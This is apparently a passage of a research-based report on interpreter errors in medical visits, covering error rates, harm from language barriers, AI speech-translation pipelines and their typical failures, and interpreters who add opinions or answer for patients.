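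Errors were more common in conversations about prognosis. In a companion analysis, *Should culture affect practice*, interpreters left out or altered 50% of what doctors said about prognosis and 59% of what patients said about it. Some relatives who interpreted may have been trying to protect the patient, but these figures also include professional interpreters.

In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study at two hospitals in Tehran, patients' relatives were told to translate everything and add nothing. By one reviewer's count, they made 61 errors in 20 interviews, and 41 of those were additions. Fifty of the 61 occurred when relatives translated the patient's Azeri into Persian for the doctor. Some imbalance is to be expected, because doctors taking a medical history ask short questions and get long answers. But every relative who lived with the patient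 added something to the patient's answers, compared with about 30% of the others. Relatives who live with the patient know more about the illness, and they seem to have shared what they knew.

The paper reports that about half of the errors were clinically important. But one reviewer rated 22 of 61 errors as clinically important and the other rated 23 of 66, which is a little over a third in each case.

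| Study | What the percentages measure | Professional | Ad hoc | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores, 2003 | Errors with a potential consequence | 53% (little or no training) | 77% | Not reported |
| Flores, 2012 | Errors with a potential consequence | 12% (2% with at least 100 hours of training) | 22% | 20% |
| Nápoles, 2015 | Text units with an error | 25% in person, 23% by video | 54% | Not studied |
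| Butow, 2011 | Interpretations not equivalent to the original | 35% | 50% | Not applicable |

None of these researchers assigned patients to interpreters at random. Nápoles and colleagues could not, because the clinic's staff thought it unethical to assign a patient an untrained interpreter. Doctors may call a professional for the harder conversations and let a relative interpret the easier ones. If so, the table understates the advantage of professionals.

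### From potential harm to actual harm

Most error studies measure only potential harm, so evidence of actual harm has to come from other kinds of research. That research usually records what happened to the patient but hardly ever what the interpreter said.

The most direct evidence comes from hospital incident reports. In *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals*, Divi, Koss and colleagues (2007) collected 1,083 adverse event reports from six hospitals over seven months in 2005. Of these, 251 concerned patients with limited English. Where the report had enough detail to classify, 49.1% of these patients' adverse events involved physical harm, compared with 29.5% for English speakers. When harm occurred, it was at least moderate in 46.8% of events for patients with limited English and 24.4% for English speakers. Communication failures contributed to 52.4% of adverse events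 for patients with limited English, compared with 35.9% for English speakers.

These figures can't show that patients with limited English are harmed more often than English speakers, because the hospitals found it too burdensome to count admissions for each group. Every percentage is a share of reported incidents, and reporting may depend on language. An English-speaking patient who nearly falls on the way to the bathroom might tell a nurse, who files a report, while a patient who speaks only Vietnamese might tell nobody about the same near miss. Reports about Vietnamese speakers would then include a higher share of serious events even if both groups faced the same risk.

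The hospitals also rarely recorded whether an interpreter was present, so Divi and colleagues could not separate bad interpreting from no interpreting. Their category "questionable advice/interpretation" does not help, because it covers clinicians who gave questionable directions or misread one another's instructions, not translation between languages. It applied to 11.2% of events for patients with limited English and 3.5% for English speakers.

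Studies that count all the patients have had mixed results. In one cited by Flores, hospitalized Spanish-speaking children whose families had asked for an interpreter had more than double the odds of a serious medical event. *Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events* analyzed 2,783 occasions when hospital staff called an emergency team to a child who was getting worse. Patients who used a language other than English were 10% more likely to move to intensive care, but the study found no association between language and adverse events or death. The raw rates of adverse events were 9% for these patients and 7% for English speakers. The study had the statistical power to detect a gap of about four percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real difference of two.

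*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies, 30 of them from the United States, on whether professional interpreters improve hospital care, but did not grade the studies' quality. In one of the clearer results, the share of patients with limited English who gave adequately informed consent to a procedure rose from 29% to 54% after a hospital put interpreter telephones at the bedside, though it remained below the share for English speakers. The same kind of telephone service made no significant difference to how well prepared patients felt to go home.

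The results on readmission and length of stay are harder to interpret. In one study in the review, 24.3% of patients who had no interpreter at either admission or discharge were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those who had one at both. In another, readmissions fell while a new interpreting service was running and then rose again, and three more studies found no link. At one hospital, patients whose doctors had used professional interpreters stayed longest, but they were also the sickest. Doctors probably try harder to find an interpreter when a case worries them, which could hide a real benefit or even make interpreters look harmful.

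The evidence from stroke care is somewhat stronger. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (2026), a systematic review, cites a study in which 74% of patients with professional interpreters received stroke care without defects, against 62% of the comparison group. These figures measure the care patients received, not how well they recovered.

### Cases where a misunderstanding led to injury

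Unlike the percentages, individual cases can connect a particular misunderstanding to an injury. Flores describes a 10-month-old girl with anemia whose parents spoke only Spanish. The pediatrician's office had no interpreter. A nurse who spoke broken Spanish explained that the girl had "low blood" and needed medicine, and the pediatrician prescribed 1.2 milliliters of an iron solution a day. The pharmacist had no interpreter either, and demonstrated the dose with a dropper while the parents nodded. The bottle's label was in English. At home the parents gave their daughter a household tablespoon, about 15 milliliters, or 12.5 times the prescribed dose. She vomited twice and spent a night in the hospital, but recovered.

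An error study would have revealed little about this visit, because nobody interpreted the dose and the nurse may not have said anything false.

The most famous case is Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old in South Florida. Price-Wise dates it to January 22, 1980, in *An Intoxicating Error*, a book about the case. Ramirez ate a fast-food hamburger and fell unconscious that evening. His Cuban family blamed the hamburger and told the doctor he was *intoxicado*, a word Cubans use for someone sick from food. Hospital staff took it to mean "intoxicated". His girlfriend also mentioned that they had been arguing. Doctors missed a brain hemorrhage, and Ramirez was left quadriplegic. Flores puts the malpractice settlement at $71 million.

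The family's explanation was itself wrong, although people usually tell this as a story about one mistranslated word. Even a perfect interpreter would have told the doctor that Ramirez had food poisoning. The correct translation would still have removed a reason to suspect drink or drugs, and a doctor might well have asked why a hamburger would leave a young man unconscious. An interpreter could also have helped the family answer further questions. Flores is right to call the injury only "potentially preventable".

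KFF Health News reports a less harmful case of confusion between similar-sounding words. A Russian-speaking patient with a sore throat arrived at an emergency department in New York State saying something like "angina", and staff ran thousands of dollars' worth of heart tests.

The National Health Law Program, an American advocacy organization, produced *The High Costs of Language Barriers in Medical Malpractice* (2010) with the public health school at the University of California, Berkeley. The report examined 1,373 malpractice claims and traced severe harm, including deaths and brain damage, to inadequate interpreting in 35 of them. In one, emergency doctors gave a 9-year-old girl the drug Reglan for what they thought was stomach flu. Her parents spoke Vietnamese, and nobody explained the drug's risks to them in their own language.

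The 35 claims are about 2.5% of the total, but that figure doesn't measure how often poor interpreting injures patients, because most injured patients never sue, and a family that couldn't follow the doctor may not know that anything went wrong. The claims do show that poor interpreting harms patients, sometimes catastrophically, which the coders' judgments alone could not establish.

### What to compare a tool with

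The iron overdose happened with no interpreter present, and the Reglan case concerned a failure to provide a competent one. Flores also describes a 3-year-old whose appendicitis went undiagnosed for hours because nobody could interpret, and who then spent 30 days in hospital. The error studies mostly describe visits where somebody was interpreting, often a professional, so their transcripts are poor evidence of the harm to patients who have no interpreter. An AI intermediary might help those patients most.

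The 20% figure for visits with no interpreter is slightly below the 22% for ad hoc interpreters, but this doesn't show that a patient is as well off alone as with a relative, because a coder can only count errors in what people tried to say. When a mother and a doctor have perhaps fifty words in common, they leave most things unsaid, and a symptom she never tries to describe isn't counted as an error.

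A tool that is worse than a trained interpreter can still be better than a relative or no interpreter, so whether it helps patients depends on whom it replaces. The California figures suggest about one serious error per visit with a professional and five with a relative. If an AI intermediary made three, it would prevent two serious errors per visit in a clinic that had relied on patients' relatives, but add two in a clinic that used it to replace professional interpreters.

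The 2026 review found that emergency departments seldom use professional interpreters, so the alternative to AI there is often not a professional. But if a hospital buys an AI tool for visits without interpreters, and it is quicker than waiting for a professional, busy staff will probably use it in other visits too.

"Professional" is also too loose a standard for a test, because it covers interpreters with very different amounts of training. In the Massachusetts study, 12% of the errors made by professionals with less than 100 hours of training had a potential consequence, compared with 2% for those with at least 100 hours. A tool could therefore match the professionals in one study and fall well short of those in another. Anyone who reports that software performs as well as a human interpreter should state the interpreter's hours of training and include results for whatever help the patients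 would otherwise have had.

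## Words left out or rendered wrongly, by people and by machines

Interpreters in the clinic studies omitted things far more often than they made any other error, while one recent test of an app found wrong words common and omissions rare. This contrast holds up fairly well for short sentences, but it weakens as the speech gets longer and varies from one language model to the next. To know what to guard against, a hospital needs to know the types of errors as well as the total. A doctor can help an interpreter leave out less by saying less at a time, but shorter sentences may not help at all when software puts in the wrong drug.

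### Omission by interpreters

Doctors can speak for long enough without pausing to strain any interpreter's memory. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded outpatient visits, averaging 78.5 words each. In one passage, the doctor mentions a possible cyst behind the knee, infection, swelling, blood work, possible treatments and a test that found no clots. An interpreter who hears all of that at once will probably convey the gist but omit an item or two.

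Nápoles and colleagues describe a doctor who told a patient that he had no infection, that everything else looked good and that he had gone to surgery for the problems on his face, then asked what had happened with that. The interpreter relayed only the part about surgery and the question, so the patient never heard that he had no infection. The interpreter, who kept only the end of the speech, may have forgotten the beginning. But the interpreter may also have decided that only the question needed an answer, and readers can't tell which from a transcript.

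Interpreters also lose words when people talk over each other. If a mother starts to answer while the doctor is adding a second question, the interpreter can pass on only one at a time and may never go back to the other. Interpreters may also skip an unfamiliar term because that is quicker than stopping the visit to ask about it.

An interpreter can also leave out a whole answer. In one visit, a sister who was interpreting left out the reply about vomiting and the ear pain. A doctor who hears about neither has less reason to look in the ears or ask whether the patient is keeping fluids down.

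An interpreter in a clinic can prevent some of these losses by interrupting. *Interpreter errors are common*, an article for clinicians, says interpreters should ask people to slow down or repeat themselves. In the California clinic, professional interpreters asked a clarifying question in about 12% of text units, and ad hoc interpreters did so in 8%.

### Substitution by interpreters

An interpreter told a patient to take two Tylenol tablets every four hours when the doctor had said every six. The interpreter surely knew the Spanish for six. Habit is one possible explanation, because many painkillers are taken every four hours and an interpreter can say the familiar interval instead of the one the doctor has just given.

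Another interpreter in the same clinic nearly made a similar error with a cough medicine. The interpreter began telling the patient to take two teaspoons twice a day, then stopped and asked in English whether it was two times or four times. Nápoles and colleagues counted this as accurate interpreting. Both interpreters had to convey a dose and a frequency, but only the second noticed a doubt and asked about it.

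Substitutions also arise when an interpreter guesses what a speaker meant. One patient said she had been given a medicine, and the interpreter told the doctor "they changed her medicine". The doctor might then have asked about an earlier drug that didn't exist. Regional words lead to the same kind of guess, as the Cuban use of *intoxicado* did in the Ramirez case.

The coders in California rated 13% of substitutions as moderately or highly significant, compared with 6% of omissions. This makes sense, because a patient who hears the wrong dose has no reason to ask about it, as they might if the dose were left out. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for about 34 of the 62 serious errors, compared with 14 for substitutions.

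### False fluency, often the doctor's own

People expect false fluency to look like the example KFF Health News gives, in which an interpreter calls an ear an "ear-o" instead of an *oreja*.

The blood pressure of "100 over 610" had a different cause. According to the transcript, the interpreter began with *sesen*, the start of *sesenta* (sixty), and then said *seiscientos diez* (six hundred and ten). The interpreter seems to have slipped from one number to the other because they start with similar sounds. Anyone who knows roughly what blood pressure numbers look like could have caught this mistake, but the one in "Tylenol every four hours" was not so easy to catch.

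Clinicians also make these errors. In the visits with hospital interpreters in Flores's 2003 study, they made 76% of the false fluency errors. The doctors and nurses were using their own Spanish with an interpreter in the room, and 42% of their errors went uncorrected. Correcting a doctor in front of a patient is awkward, and an interpreter who is preparing the next sentence may not be listening for mistakes in the doctor's Spanish.

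A hospital that replaces the interpreter with an app will still have the errors that clinicians make when they speak Spanish themselves. It may also lose the person who had been correcting more than half of those errors.

### A speech pipeline, stage by stage

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical speech pipeline, an English and Spanish system built at UTHealth Houston. It records speech, turns it into text, cleans up the text, translates it and reads the translation aloud. Each stage receives only what the previous one produced, so an early error reaches every later stage. The table follows the doctor's instruction, "Take one tablet twice a day with food, and stop if you get a rash," through the four main stages, with an invented example of a failure at each.

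| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Example of a failure | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture and turn detection | Sound in the room | A recording of one turn | The doctor pauses after "with food", and the recording ends there. | Omission |
| Recognition | The recording | English text | The text reads "stop if you get a rush". | Substitution |
| Translation | English text | Spanish text | The text has *rasguño* (scratch) or the non-existent *rasho*. | Substitution or false fluency |
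| Synthetic voice | Spanish text | Spanish speech | The voice misreads a number or pauses in the wrong place. | Substitution, or none of the five |

#### Capture and turn detection

The software first has to detect when a speaker has finished, often by waiting for a silence of a set length. If that length is too short, the software cuts people off while they think, and if it is too long, everyone waits after every sentence. Patients who are in pain, elderly or unsure how to describe a symptom pause a lot, so the software may cut them off even when the setting suits the doctor.

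Splitting speech in the wrong place also causes translation errors, because half a sentence gives a translation model little context. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues, 2025) found that Google Translate worked best on medium-length passages.

#### Recognition

The recognition stage turns the recording into text in the speaker's language. Its typical error is to substitute a similar-sounding word, as when the app in Brandenberger's test transcribed "little one" as "Italy won".

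Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Fifty errors in a conversation of 1,000 words give a rate of 5%, whichever words they fall on. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one wrong word reverses the meaning, with "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding".

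Ellis and colleagues studied how often such errors matter, using 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech from eye-surgery follow-up calls and mock primary care visits, all in English. Two clinicians compared each with the correct version and judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most errors would not have. Word error rate and the other standard measures were poor predictors of which ones would. The clinicians initially agreed on 79% of cases, with a kappa of 0.54, about the same as Flores's coders at their first attempt, so judging clinical significance seems to be no easier when a machine makes the errors.

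Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, notes that a transcript can be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug. Behling therefore counts only errors in terms from a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. This method would catch a swapped drug but miss the bleeding example, because the word that changed, "is", is not on the list.

Accent and dialect make speech recognition harder. In Brandenberger's test, the Mandarin words for four and ten were at particular risk of being confused when the speaker used a Taiwanese dialect. This mistake is much more dangerous than an error like "Italy won", because either number could plausibly be a dose or the number of days a patient has had a fever.

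Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, provide a rough estimate of how much speech recognition adds to translation errors. They entered transcripts of 20 real consultations into Google Translate as text, and a research assistant read the same transcripts aloud to UD Talk, a speech app that relies mainly on Google's translation. The two outputs were identical in 87% of 2,450 exchanges, so speech recognition changed the translation in at most about 13%.

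One trained person reading from a page is close to ideal input, and the tools would surely do worse with real patients. Even so, only 75% of the cardiology exchanges matched, compared with 97% in pulmonology. Identical output was not necessarily good. Professional interpreters rated a selection of exchanges for accuracy, giving both tools a median of 2 out of 5 and GPT-4o, which worked from the same text, a 5. Translation was apparently a bigger problem than recognition for this pair of languages.

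#### Cleaning up the transcript

Some systems use a language model to correct the transcript before translating it, which can fix errors but also create them. *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a pilot study of medical lectures in mixed Korean and English, lists recognition errors that survived the correction, such as "lipocyte" (a fat cell) for lymphocyte (a white blood cell) and "tissue adenoma" (a benign tumor) for tissue edema (swelling). It also lists errors that appeared during processing. Preventing hypokalemia (low potassium) became preventing *hyper*kalemia (high potassium), and a passage on drugs that damage hearing gained a mention of ibuprofen that the lecturer had never made.

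*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) tested an older language model, DeepSeek v2, on correcting a transcript of Chinese speech. The original transcript had 5.06 errors per 100 characters. When the researchers simply asked the model to correct it, the rate rose to 53.10, mostly because the model inserted text nobody had spoken. When they added several checking steps, the rate fell to 4.69, slightly below the original.

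With the checks in place, substitutions (wrong words) fell from 4.65 to 4.00 per 100 characters, but deletions (missing words) rose from 0.29 to 0.49 and insertions (invented words) from 0.12 to 0.20. This could be worse for a clinic even though total errors fell, because a missing word may go unnoticed, whereas a wrong one often makes the sentence look odd.

#### Translation

By this stage the system is working with text, and good language models now handle some things well that people might expect them to get wrong, such as negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that models almost always kept negative test sentences negative when translating them. Chinese looked like an exception, but about 90% of the apparent failures from Chinese to English were translations such as "unclear" for "not clear", which the automatic check didn't recognize as negative.

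When a "not" goes missing in a speech pipeline, speech recognition is more likely than translation to be the cause. The translation model receives "there isn't some extra bleeding" and translates it accurately.

However, a translation can keep the "not" and still change the meaning, and a check that looked only for negatives would miss the error. In one of Feinberg's passages, a doctor told a patient to do something every morning "even if you don't have a headache". Google Translate interpreted this, and a professional translated the result back into English as "If you don't have a headache every morning." The result kept the negative but lost "even", and a daily instruction became a condition.

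Language models handle negation much worse when answering a question than when translating one. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negated form in 37% to 71% of cases, such as naming Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. A model might therefore translate "Which of these should I not take together?" correctly and then answer it wrongly, which is a reason to treat translating and answering as separate skills.

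A system can mistranslate a number even when it has transcribed the speech correctly. In Brandenberger's test, an Urdu speaker said that a child would normally have had two or three more diapers. The Urdu transcript was correct, but the English translation was "between one and 2000 diapers". A doctor would notice an error this absurd, just as they would notice a blood pressure of 100 over 610. A change from six to four is easier to miss, so the errors people remember from these tests probably aren't the ones that would do the most harm.

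Medical terms cause trouble for models much as they do for people. In *MedCOD*, Salim, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a short glossary of the medical terms in each sentence before asking for a Spanish translation. The glossary alone raised Qwen2.5-14B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 31 to 36, so vocabulary had been part of that model's difficulty. Interpreters prepare in the same way when they look up terms before a cardiology visit.

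Languages with little training data are a more serious problem. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports that in Spanish, 7% of sections had errors that could affect care, whether AI or professionals translated them. In Somali, 92% of AI-translated sections had such errors, compared with 13% of professionally translated ones.

Some failures in less common languages resemble false fluency. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) found that models, especially open ones, sometimes produced text in the wrong language when translating into African languages. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on languages they could know only from a grammar supplied with the task. GPT-5's most common errors included choosing the wrong word, copying a source word unchanged and leaving words out. Models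 also sometimes invented words that did not exist in the supplied language, similar to the human error "ear-o".

#### Synthetic voice

The last stage is reading the translation aloud. Singh and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors in their scripted test were in delivery, such as a monotone, an abrupt phrase or a misplaced pause, and not in meaning. One awkward sentence was a question about whether the patient was still rinsing the nose with budesonide, a steroid.

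None of the five categories covers a misplaced pause, but a pause can change a sentence's meaning. In Spanish, *No tome aspirina* means "Don't take aspirin", while *No, tome aspirina* means "No, take aspirin". The words are identical, so a listener can tell the sentences apart only by the pause and the tone. A coder comparing written transcripts might well miss the difference.

### Speech models that skip the transcript

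An end-to-end speech model translates speech in one language into speech or text in another without passing a transcript between programs. In a pipeline, the recognition stage has to choose between "rash" and "rush", and the translation model receives the transcript without the ambiguous audio. An end-to-end model can use the audio and the rest of the sentence together. It also has access to the speaker's tone, which a plain transcript omits.

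*MedAstra* (2026) offers some evidence that working directly from speech helps with medical terms, though the task was answering spoken questions, not translating. A system got 71.6% of the medical terms right from an ordinary transcript, 82.4% from a corrected one, and 89.6% directly from speech. The gain was larger for rare terms, where recall rose from 59% with the ordinary transcript to 82% directly from speech.

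The disadvantage of an end-to-end system is that the doctor may have no transcript to check. If a pipeline displays "Italy won", the doctor can see the speech recognition error. An end-to-end system can also display a transcript, but if it produces the transcript separately from the translation, the transcript may be right while the translation is wrong.

### Why fluent speech hides errors

The interpreter who said "100 over 610" stumbled before giving the figure. Hesitation is an unreliable sign of error, but it is one of the few available to a doctor who knows no Spanish. The doctor can hear an interpreter hesitate, start again or sound unsure, and can ask what the problem is.

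Software removes even this warning. Developers train translation models on huge numbers of well-formed sentences, so a model will usually turn a garbled transcript into a well-formed sentence about something else. The synthetic voice then reads it in the same confident tone as every other sentence. When the voice does pause oddly, as in the question about budesonide, the translation may still be accurate. Doctors who have learned to listen for an interpreter's hesitation may therefore worry about the wrong sentences.

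Better models could make errors harder to notice, because a clumsy translation puts people on their guard. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, audited English translations of Buddhist scriptures by four leading models and warned that fluent text can conceal major errors. In one passage, demons' daughters promise their father that they will capture a man and bring him under the father's power. The translation had them promising to capture their father. The English reads naturally, and only someone who knew the original would object. A doctor who heard that a patient hit her husband, when she had said that he hit her, would likewise find nothing wrong with the English.

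### Do people omit and machines substitute?

Omissions made up 67% of the professionals' errors in the California clinic, while substitutions and false fluency together made up 23%. Google Translate showed the opposite pattern in Brandenberger's test of 545 passages across five languages, omitting words from 5 passages and misrecognizing words in 69.

An interpreter who doesn't catch a word can leave it out, but a speech recognition program tends to match an unclear sound to the most likely word. In the Chinese speech test, 92% of the errors in the uncorrected transcript were substitutions.

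But the passages in Brandenberger's test came from a prepared scenario, and the participants spoke them in manageable pieces. Feinberg and colleagues used longer passages of real speech, including "um" and "ah", and report that omissions were frequent. One doctor explained that a test would look for autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, such as rheumatoid arthritis. Translated back into English, the app's version included laboratory tests and "self-prevention" but no disease. This could count as an omission, a substitution or both, and a coder who records only the most serious error in each passage would have to choose.

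Language models seem to omit content when translating hesitant speech, even when they work from text. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) examined 3,154 errors that models made in translating it. Missing content was one of the three most common types, along with incorrect language and dropped hesitations. Quality fell most when speakers corrected themselves partway through. If a doctor says "take two, no, one tablet," for example, the model has to omit "two" and keep "one."

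Longer texts cause more problems for machines as well as people, although the lengths are very different. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that when a model translated each document in one go, its translations of the longest documents were clearly shorter than human ones. Splitting the documents into parts reduced the gap. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) found that missing and invented content both rose sharply with length in many open models. The cause can't be quite the same as in a human interpreter, since the model still has the whole text available. But ordinary text generation doesn't ensure that a model translates every sentence, and a shortened translation can read as well as a complete one. Long discharge instructions are at greater risk of this than a doctor's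 question.

In the audit of Buddhist texts, the frequency of omissions depended heavily on the model. Omission was the most common major error, with 52 cases out of 169, but Grok 4.3 produced 48 of them. The other three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 53 major errors between them, and only 4 were omissions. The overall count therefore seems to be weak evidence against the idea that machines mostly substitute. Metzger and colleagues examined only translations that differed markedly from three published ones, so they may have missed small omissions. Ancient scripture also differs greatly from what people say in a clinic. Still, all four models translated the same passages from the same instructions, and Grok's pattern of errors was very different from the others'.

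The fairest test would have people and software interpret the same natural speech and count each type of error under the same rules. Feinberg and colleagues had both interpret the same passages, but they graded whole passages as right or wrong and didn't publish counts by type. For now, it is reasonable to expect that people will tend to omit words and machines will tend to substitute wrong ones when interpreting short, clear sentences. It would be a mistake to rely on that difference for long speeches, long documents or an untested model.

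If the contrast holds in a particular clinic, software that makes fewer errors than an interpreter won't necessarily be safer. At the rates in the California study, 100 omissions would include about 6 serious errors and 100 substitutions about 13. If the interpreter made only omissions and the software made only substitutions, the software could make half as many errors and still make about as many serious ones. This assumes that a machine's substitutions are as dangerous as a person's, which the California study couldn't test because it included only human interpreters.

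## Additions, opinions and answering for the patient

In Flores's 2003 study, a doctor wanted a mother to put hydrocortisone cream on the rash on her child's face, but the interpreter told her to put it on the whole body. An interpreter in the same study told a mother not to answer personal questions. Mishearing could explain the mistake about the cream, but the advice about personal questions was the interpreter's own, since neither the doctor nor the mother had said anything like it.

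Interpreters who add information, give opinions or answer for the patient often have a reason, sometimes a good one, so these errors are harder to judge than a forgotten sentence. These errors also matter more for language models than for older translation software, because developers train chat models to explain and answer questions.

### From relaying to taking part

Some additions are the interpreter's own conclusions. A patient in the California clinic said his ears were fine but he couldn't hear well, and that they felt more plugged up on some days than others. The interpreter told the doctor his ears were OK and "It's just that he is deaf." The doctor heard a diagnosis instead of a symptom that came and went and might have suggested wax or fluid. Nápoles and colleagues found that additions, like substitutions, were more often clinically significant than other errors.

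Interpreters also add what they already know. For *I am not a robot!* (2008), Hsieh interviewed 26 professional interpreters in the American Midwest and recorded two Mandarin interpreters at work. At a newborn's first check-up, the clinician asked whether this was the mother's first baby. The interpreter, who had worked with the mother at several prenatal appointments, replied "No, the second one" without asking her. When the clinician asked whether the baby was a boy or a girl, the interpreter passed the question on to the mother.

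The interpreter's answer was presumably right and saved a few seconds. But the clinician was meeting both women for the first time and could not tell which answers came from the mother. An interpreter can fairly safely answer from memory how many children a patient has, but her memory is much less reliable on whether the patient is still taking her tablets.

In a more worrying case from the California study, an interpreter answered two of a doctor's questions without passing them on to the patient. When the doctor asked what the problem was, the interpreter replied that the patient was complaining of chest pain. When the doctor asked how often she had it, the interpreter replied, "She says that for a week she is having a pain in the chest." This gave the duration instead of the frequency, and "she says" suggests that someone had just asked her. Pain on every flight of stairs is different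 from a single episode, and the patient had no chance to say which she had.

Ad hoc interpreters answered for someone in 16% of text units, or about 19 times a visit, while professionals did so in 1%, or about once a visit. Ad hoc interpreters gave roughly three-quarters of all such answers in the study, although they interpreted only five visits and professionals interpreted the other 27.

Interpreters can voice their own opinions to either the doctor or the patient. A doctor in the California clinic asked when a patient had last seen an eye doctor, and the answer was never. The interpreter relayed this and added in English, "That doesn't make sense for diabetes though." The remark was reasonable, since people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but the coders still classed it as editorializing. The doctor could probably tell that the opinion was the interpreter's, but the patient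 didn't speak the language in which her care was being discussed.

*I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* (Torkpoor, Fioretos and colleagues, 2022) describes an interpreter in a Swedish memory clinic who knew the patient privately. While the clinician was out of the room, the interpreter gave the patient an opinion, saying that they had both grown old, that illnesses come and that they shouldn't complain. The patient said little about himself after that. A coder who compared only the clinician's words with their translation would have found nothing wrong.

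Hsieh's related objection is that error categories record how the words changed but not why. Interpreters can make the same change for different reasons, such as leaving out a remark to save time, to spare the patient an insult or because they didn't understand it. Better vocabulary training would help only with the last of these. A later study, *The relationship between role-shifting and errors in nurse-interpreter dialogue*, tried to get closer to the reasons by examining whether nurses who interpreted were speaking as a nurse, an interpreter or a fellow human when they made each error.

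### What an interpreter is supposed to do

Some hold that an interpreter should render everything and add nothing, which researchers call the conduit role. According to *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians*, the US national standards for healthcare interpreters require them to render all messages without adding, omitting or substituting. Under Sweden's official guidelines, interpreters should similarly interpret everything, speak in the first person and stay neutral.

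The best argument for this rule is that the doctor and the patient can't check the interpreter. They can treat the words they hear as each other's only if they know that the interpreter adds nothing, even to improve the message. The rule also protects the patient's right to speak for herself. A hospital interpreting manager told Hsieh that interpreters who rush to advocate for patients keep them from becoming empowered. In *It's the difference between life and death* (Wu and Rawal, 2017), one of the 15 Toronto interpreters similarly said that an impartial voice gives a powerless patient a way to choose.

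Interpreters who use their own judgment don't always use it in the patient's interest. Davidson (2000), in *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper*, studied hospital interpreters in Spanish-English medical interviews and found that they took an active part in diagnosis by helping to decide which of the patient's remarks were relevant. They tended to side with the institution, and Davidson concludes that their priority was to keep the interview on track and the doctor on schedule.

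Some interpreters say openly that they filter. One in the Swedish study asked why they should interpret "everything else" if a patient was in hospital for stomach pain. An interpreter in Hsieh's study said she would have discouraged a first-time mother from seeking treatment for her baby because "it was not a big deal". She may have been right about that baby, but she was not a clinician.

The other view, which also has professional support, is that the interpreter's job includes clarifying, explaining culture and sometimes speaking up for the patient. The Cross Cultural Health Care Program, which runs a widely used 40-hour American course, teaches four roles: conduit, clarifier, cultural broker and advocate. It teaches interpreters to choose the least invasive role that will still ensure effective communication and care.

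Sometimes a literal rendering doesn't communicate much. When a clinician asked a Mandarin-speaking patient whether she had ever heard of Equal, the interpreter explained that it was an American brand of sugar substitute. The patient said no, as she might have done anyway, but the explanation helped her understand the question.

In another of Hsieh's recordings, a mother had told the interpreter that she was worried about her baby's weight but hadn't raised it with the clinician. The interpreter asked her in Chinese whether she had wanted to ask about it. She said yes, so the interpreter asked the clinician, who said that a loss of six ounces was normal. The mother decided whether to ask, but she would have stayed worried if the interpreter had acted only as a conduit. In a different visit, the same interpreter went further and asked the clinician about stem cell storage while the patient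 sat by, and the clinician ended up talking to the interpreter.

There is also a safety argument for interpreters speaking up. Wu and Rawal note that the US government's patient-safety agency has encouraged interpreters to voice safety concerns. One of their interpreters imagined nurses preparing a patient for heart surgery when she had come for surgery on her finger. It would be absurd for an interpreter to relay every word accurately and not mention the mistake. But several interpreters were uneasy about speaking up, and one feared being unwelcome in the clinic as a "whistleblower".

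*Medical Interpreting and Cross-Cultural Communication* (Angelelli, 2009) draws on more than 300 medical encounters at a bilingual hospital to challenge the idea that interpreters are mere conduits. Together with Davidson's work, it is good evidence that the conduit role poorly describes what interpreters do. Acting as a conduit could still be a sensible rule, since people often break sensible rules, and the gatekeeping Davidson described could even be a reason to enforce it more strictly.

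Interpreters don't divide neatly into conduits and advocates. Of Hsieh's 26 interpreters, 21 claimed some form of the conduit role, and only one said she was an advocate at all times. Even interpreters who see themselves as conduits change words. When a clinician asked, "Does she have any family history of diabetes?", the interpreter changed "she" to "you", so the clinician seemed to be speaking directly to the patient. Few people would object to that. The serious disagreement is over changes that affect what someone learns or decides, and it matters a great deal whether that person knows about them.

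### The alterations that helped

About a fifth of the clinically significant alterations that Jackson and colleagues found in Seattle helped the doctor and patient understand each other. Helpful alterations occurred in 1% of utterances, or roughly one a visit, and harmful ones in 4%, or roughly four or five a visit.

Most of the helpful changes added practical details to the doctor's instructions, such as where to find the laboratory or how to get a refill sooner. In one visit, a doctor recommended a second cataract operation. The interpreter translated the recommendation word for word, then told the doctor in English that the problem was funding. The interpreter had been with the patient at an earlier appointment, where staff had suggested seeing a social worker about coverage. Without knowing about the funding problem, the doctor might have booked an operation the patient couldn't pay for.

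Omissions made up about half of all alterations in the study, and many of them were probably unintended. The helpful changes were mostly additions. Among changes that interpreters made on purpose, the share that helped could therefore be well above a fifth, so the study doesn't show that interpreters who intervene do harm four times out of five.

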